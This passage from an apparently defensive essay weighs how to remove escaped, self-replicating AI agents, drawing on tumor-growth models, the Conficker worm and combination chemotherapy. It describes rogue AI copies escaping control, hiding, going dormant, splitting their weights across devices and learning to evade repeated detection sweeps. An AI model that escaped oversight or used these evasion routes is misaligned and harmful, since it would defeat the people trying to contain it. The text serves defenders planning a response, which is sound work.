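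Conficker is an example of this kind of planning, although by a person. The worm's author raised the number of domains from 250 to 50,000 a day specifically to defeat the Working Group's method. Internet News' *Researchers* quotes the security researcher Mikko Hypponen as saying of the people behind the worm that "they are watching us".

### The arguments for and against sparing detectable copies

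The best argument for sparing detectable copies is that repeated partial removals might leave defenders facing an equally large population that their methods could no longer detect. Detectable copies left in place would occupy computers that hidden copies could otherwise use. This would help most if the copies needed scarce data-center processors and had already taken most of those they could reach. Hiding would also have to slow copying considerably, and hidden and detectable copies would have to compete instead of helping each other. Researchers have not established any of this.

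Defenders could also learn from the copies they spare. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done from their messages, and defenders might find hidden copies by watching which copies the detectable ones contact. But defenders could do this by studying a few copies under close control while removing all the others.

Sparing detectable copies could gain defenders almost no time. In the earlier tumor model, containment lasted less than 1 percent longer than elimination when the tumor filled 1 percent of its capacity. The same equations apply to 10,000 copies on a million devices. Suppose 100 of the copies are evasive and would double every 15 days if they had plenty of room. If defenders remove all the detectable copies at once, the evasive ones reach 10,000 in about 100 days. If defenders spare just enough detectable copies to keep the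 total at 10,000, the evasive ones take less than a day longer to reach that number. On an average day during that period, nearly five times as many copies would be running as under elimination.

Even if computers were scarce, defenders who remove an AI copy could keep others from taking its place by fixing the weakness that let it in. Doctors have no equivalent option when a drug kills a cancer cell and frees space for its neighbors. A secured computer is as unavailable to an evasive copy as one already occupied by another copy, but it does no harm.

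In the earlier example of a tumor at half of its capacity, elimination failed after 196 days and containment after 341. If every removal also closed off the space it created, elimination would fail only after about 675 days, because the survivors could grow only into the remaining free space. Sparing copies to keep computers occupied therefore makes sense only where defenders cannot secure those computers.

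That could still be a large number of computers. Before Conficker appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that the worm first exploited, yet The Rendon Group cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. An AI that can discover new weaknesses could also get into some computers that defenders thought they had secured.

The strongest objection to sparing is that detectable copies may not stay detectable, because they could modify their successors or learn to hide from other copies. *Interactive Alignment* notes that useful strategies can spread among agents through text, code and files, even between agents with no common ancestor. It also warns that "weak defenses provide a dangerous training signal to rogue agents." Spared copies would have more time to test what defenders tolerate and pass on what they learn.

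The danger that removal will select for evasion is a reason to make removal more complete, as well as a reason to hold back. If a search finds 90 percent of the copies and is repeated every month with the same method, the survivors can learn how to evade it.

### Early removal by several methods

Combination chemotherapy can cure some cancers because few cells resist several drugs at once. Defenders could likewise combine several detection methods, such as scanning computers for model files, looking for unusual network traffic, and checking who is paying for rented processors. If three methods each missed one copy in 100, and their misses were independent, only one copy in a million would escape all three. There would then be about a 1 percent chance that any copy in a population of 10,000 survived.

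If defenders used the methods one after another, the copies that survived each method would have time to multiply and adapt. Cadotte shows that alternating between two controls can even make a population grow when either control alone would eliminate it. Suppose the first control stops type B copies from reproducing but lets each type A copy leave two successors of type B. The second does the reverse. Under either control alone, the population dies out within two generations. If defenders alternate, starting with the first control and a population of only type A copies, the population doubles every generation.

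The methods also have to fail for different reasons. One mutation can sometimes protect a cancer cell from several drugs, and one trait could likewise protect an AI copy from several methods. A dormant copy, like those in Gruetzemacher's example, sends almost no traffic and rents no processors, so it would escape both of those checks. At least one method would have to work on copies that are not running. Even a scan for model files might fail if the AI had split its weights among many devices.

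Removal should be easier early on, when the copies are fewer and less varied. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on identifiable computers and networks and has not yet set up backups elsewhere. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration among agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. If a rogue population has such a threshold, defenders might not need to find every copy, because a remnant below it would fail to take off. Deliberately keeping many detectable copies alive could hold the population above the threshold.

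Acting this quickly requires preparation. Vermeer concludes that governments and companies should agree on a coordinated response before a crisis, which would make local and regional measures possible and reduce the need for drastic global ones. The Conficker Working Group had to build much of its cooperation during the outbreak, and it depended on ICANN and national domain registries to block the worm's domains. Defenders could not use that method against a rogue AI that coordinated without domains.
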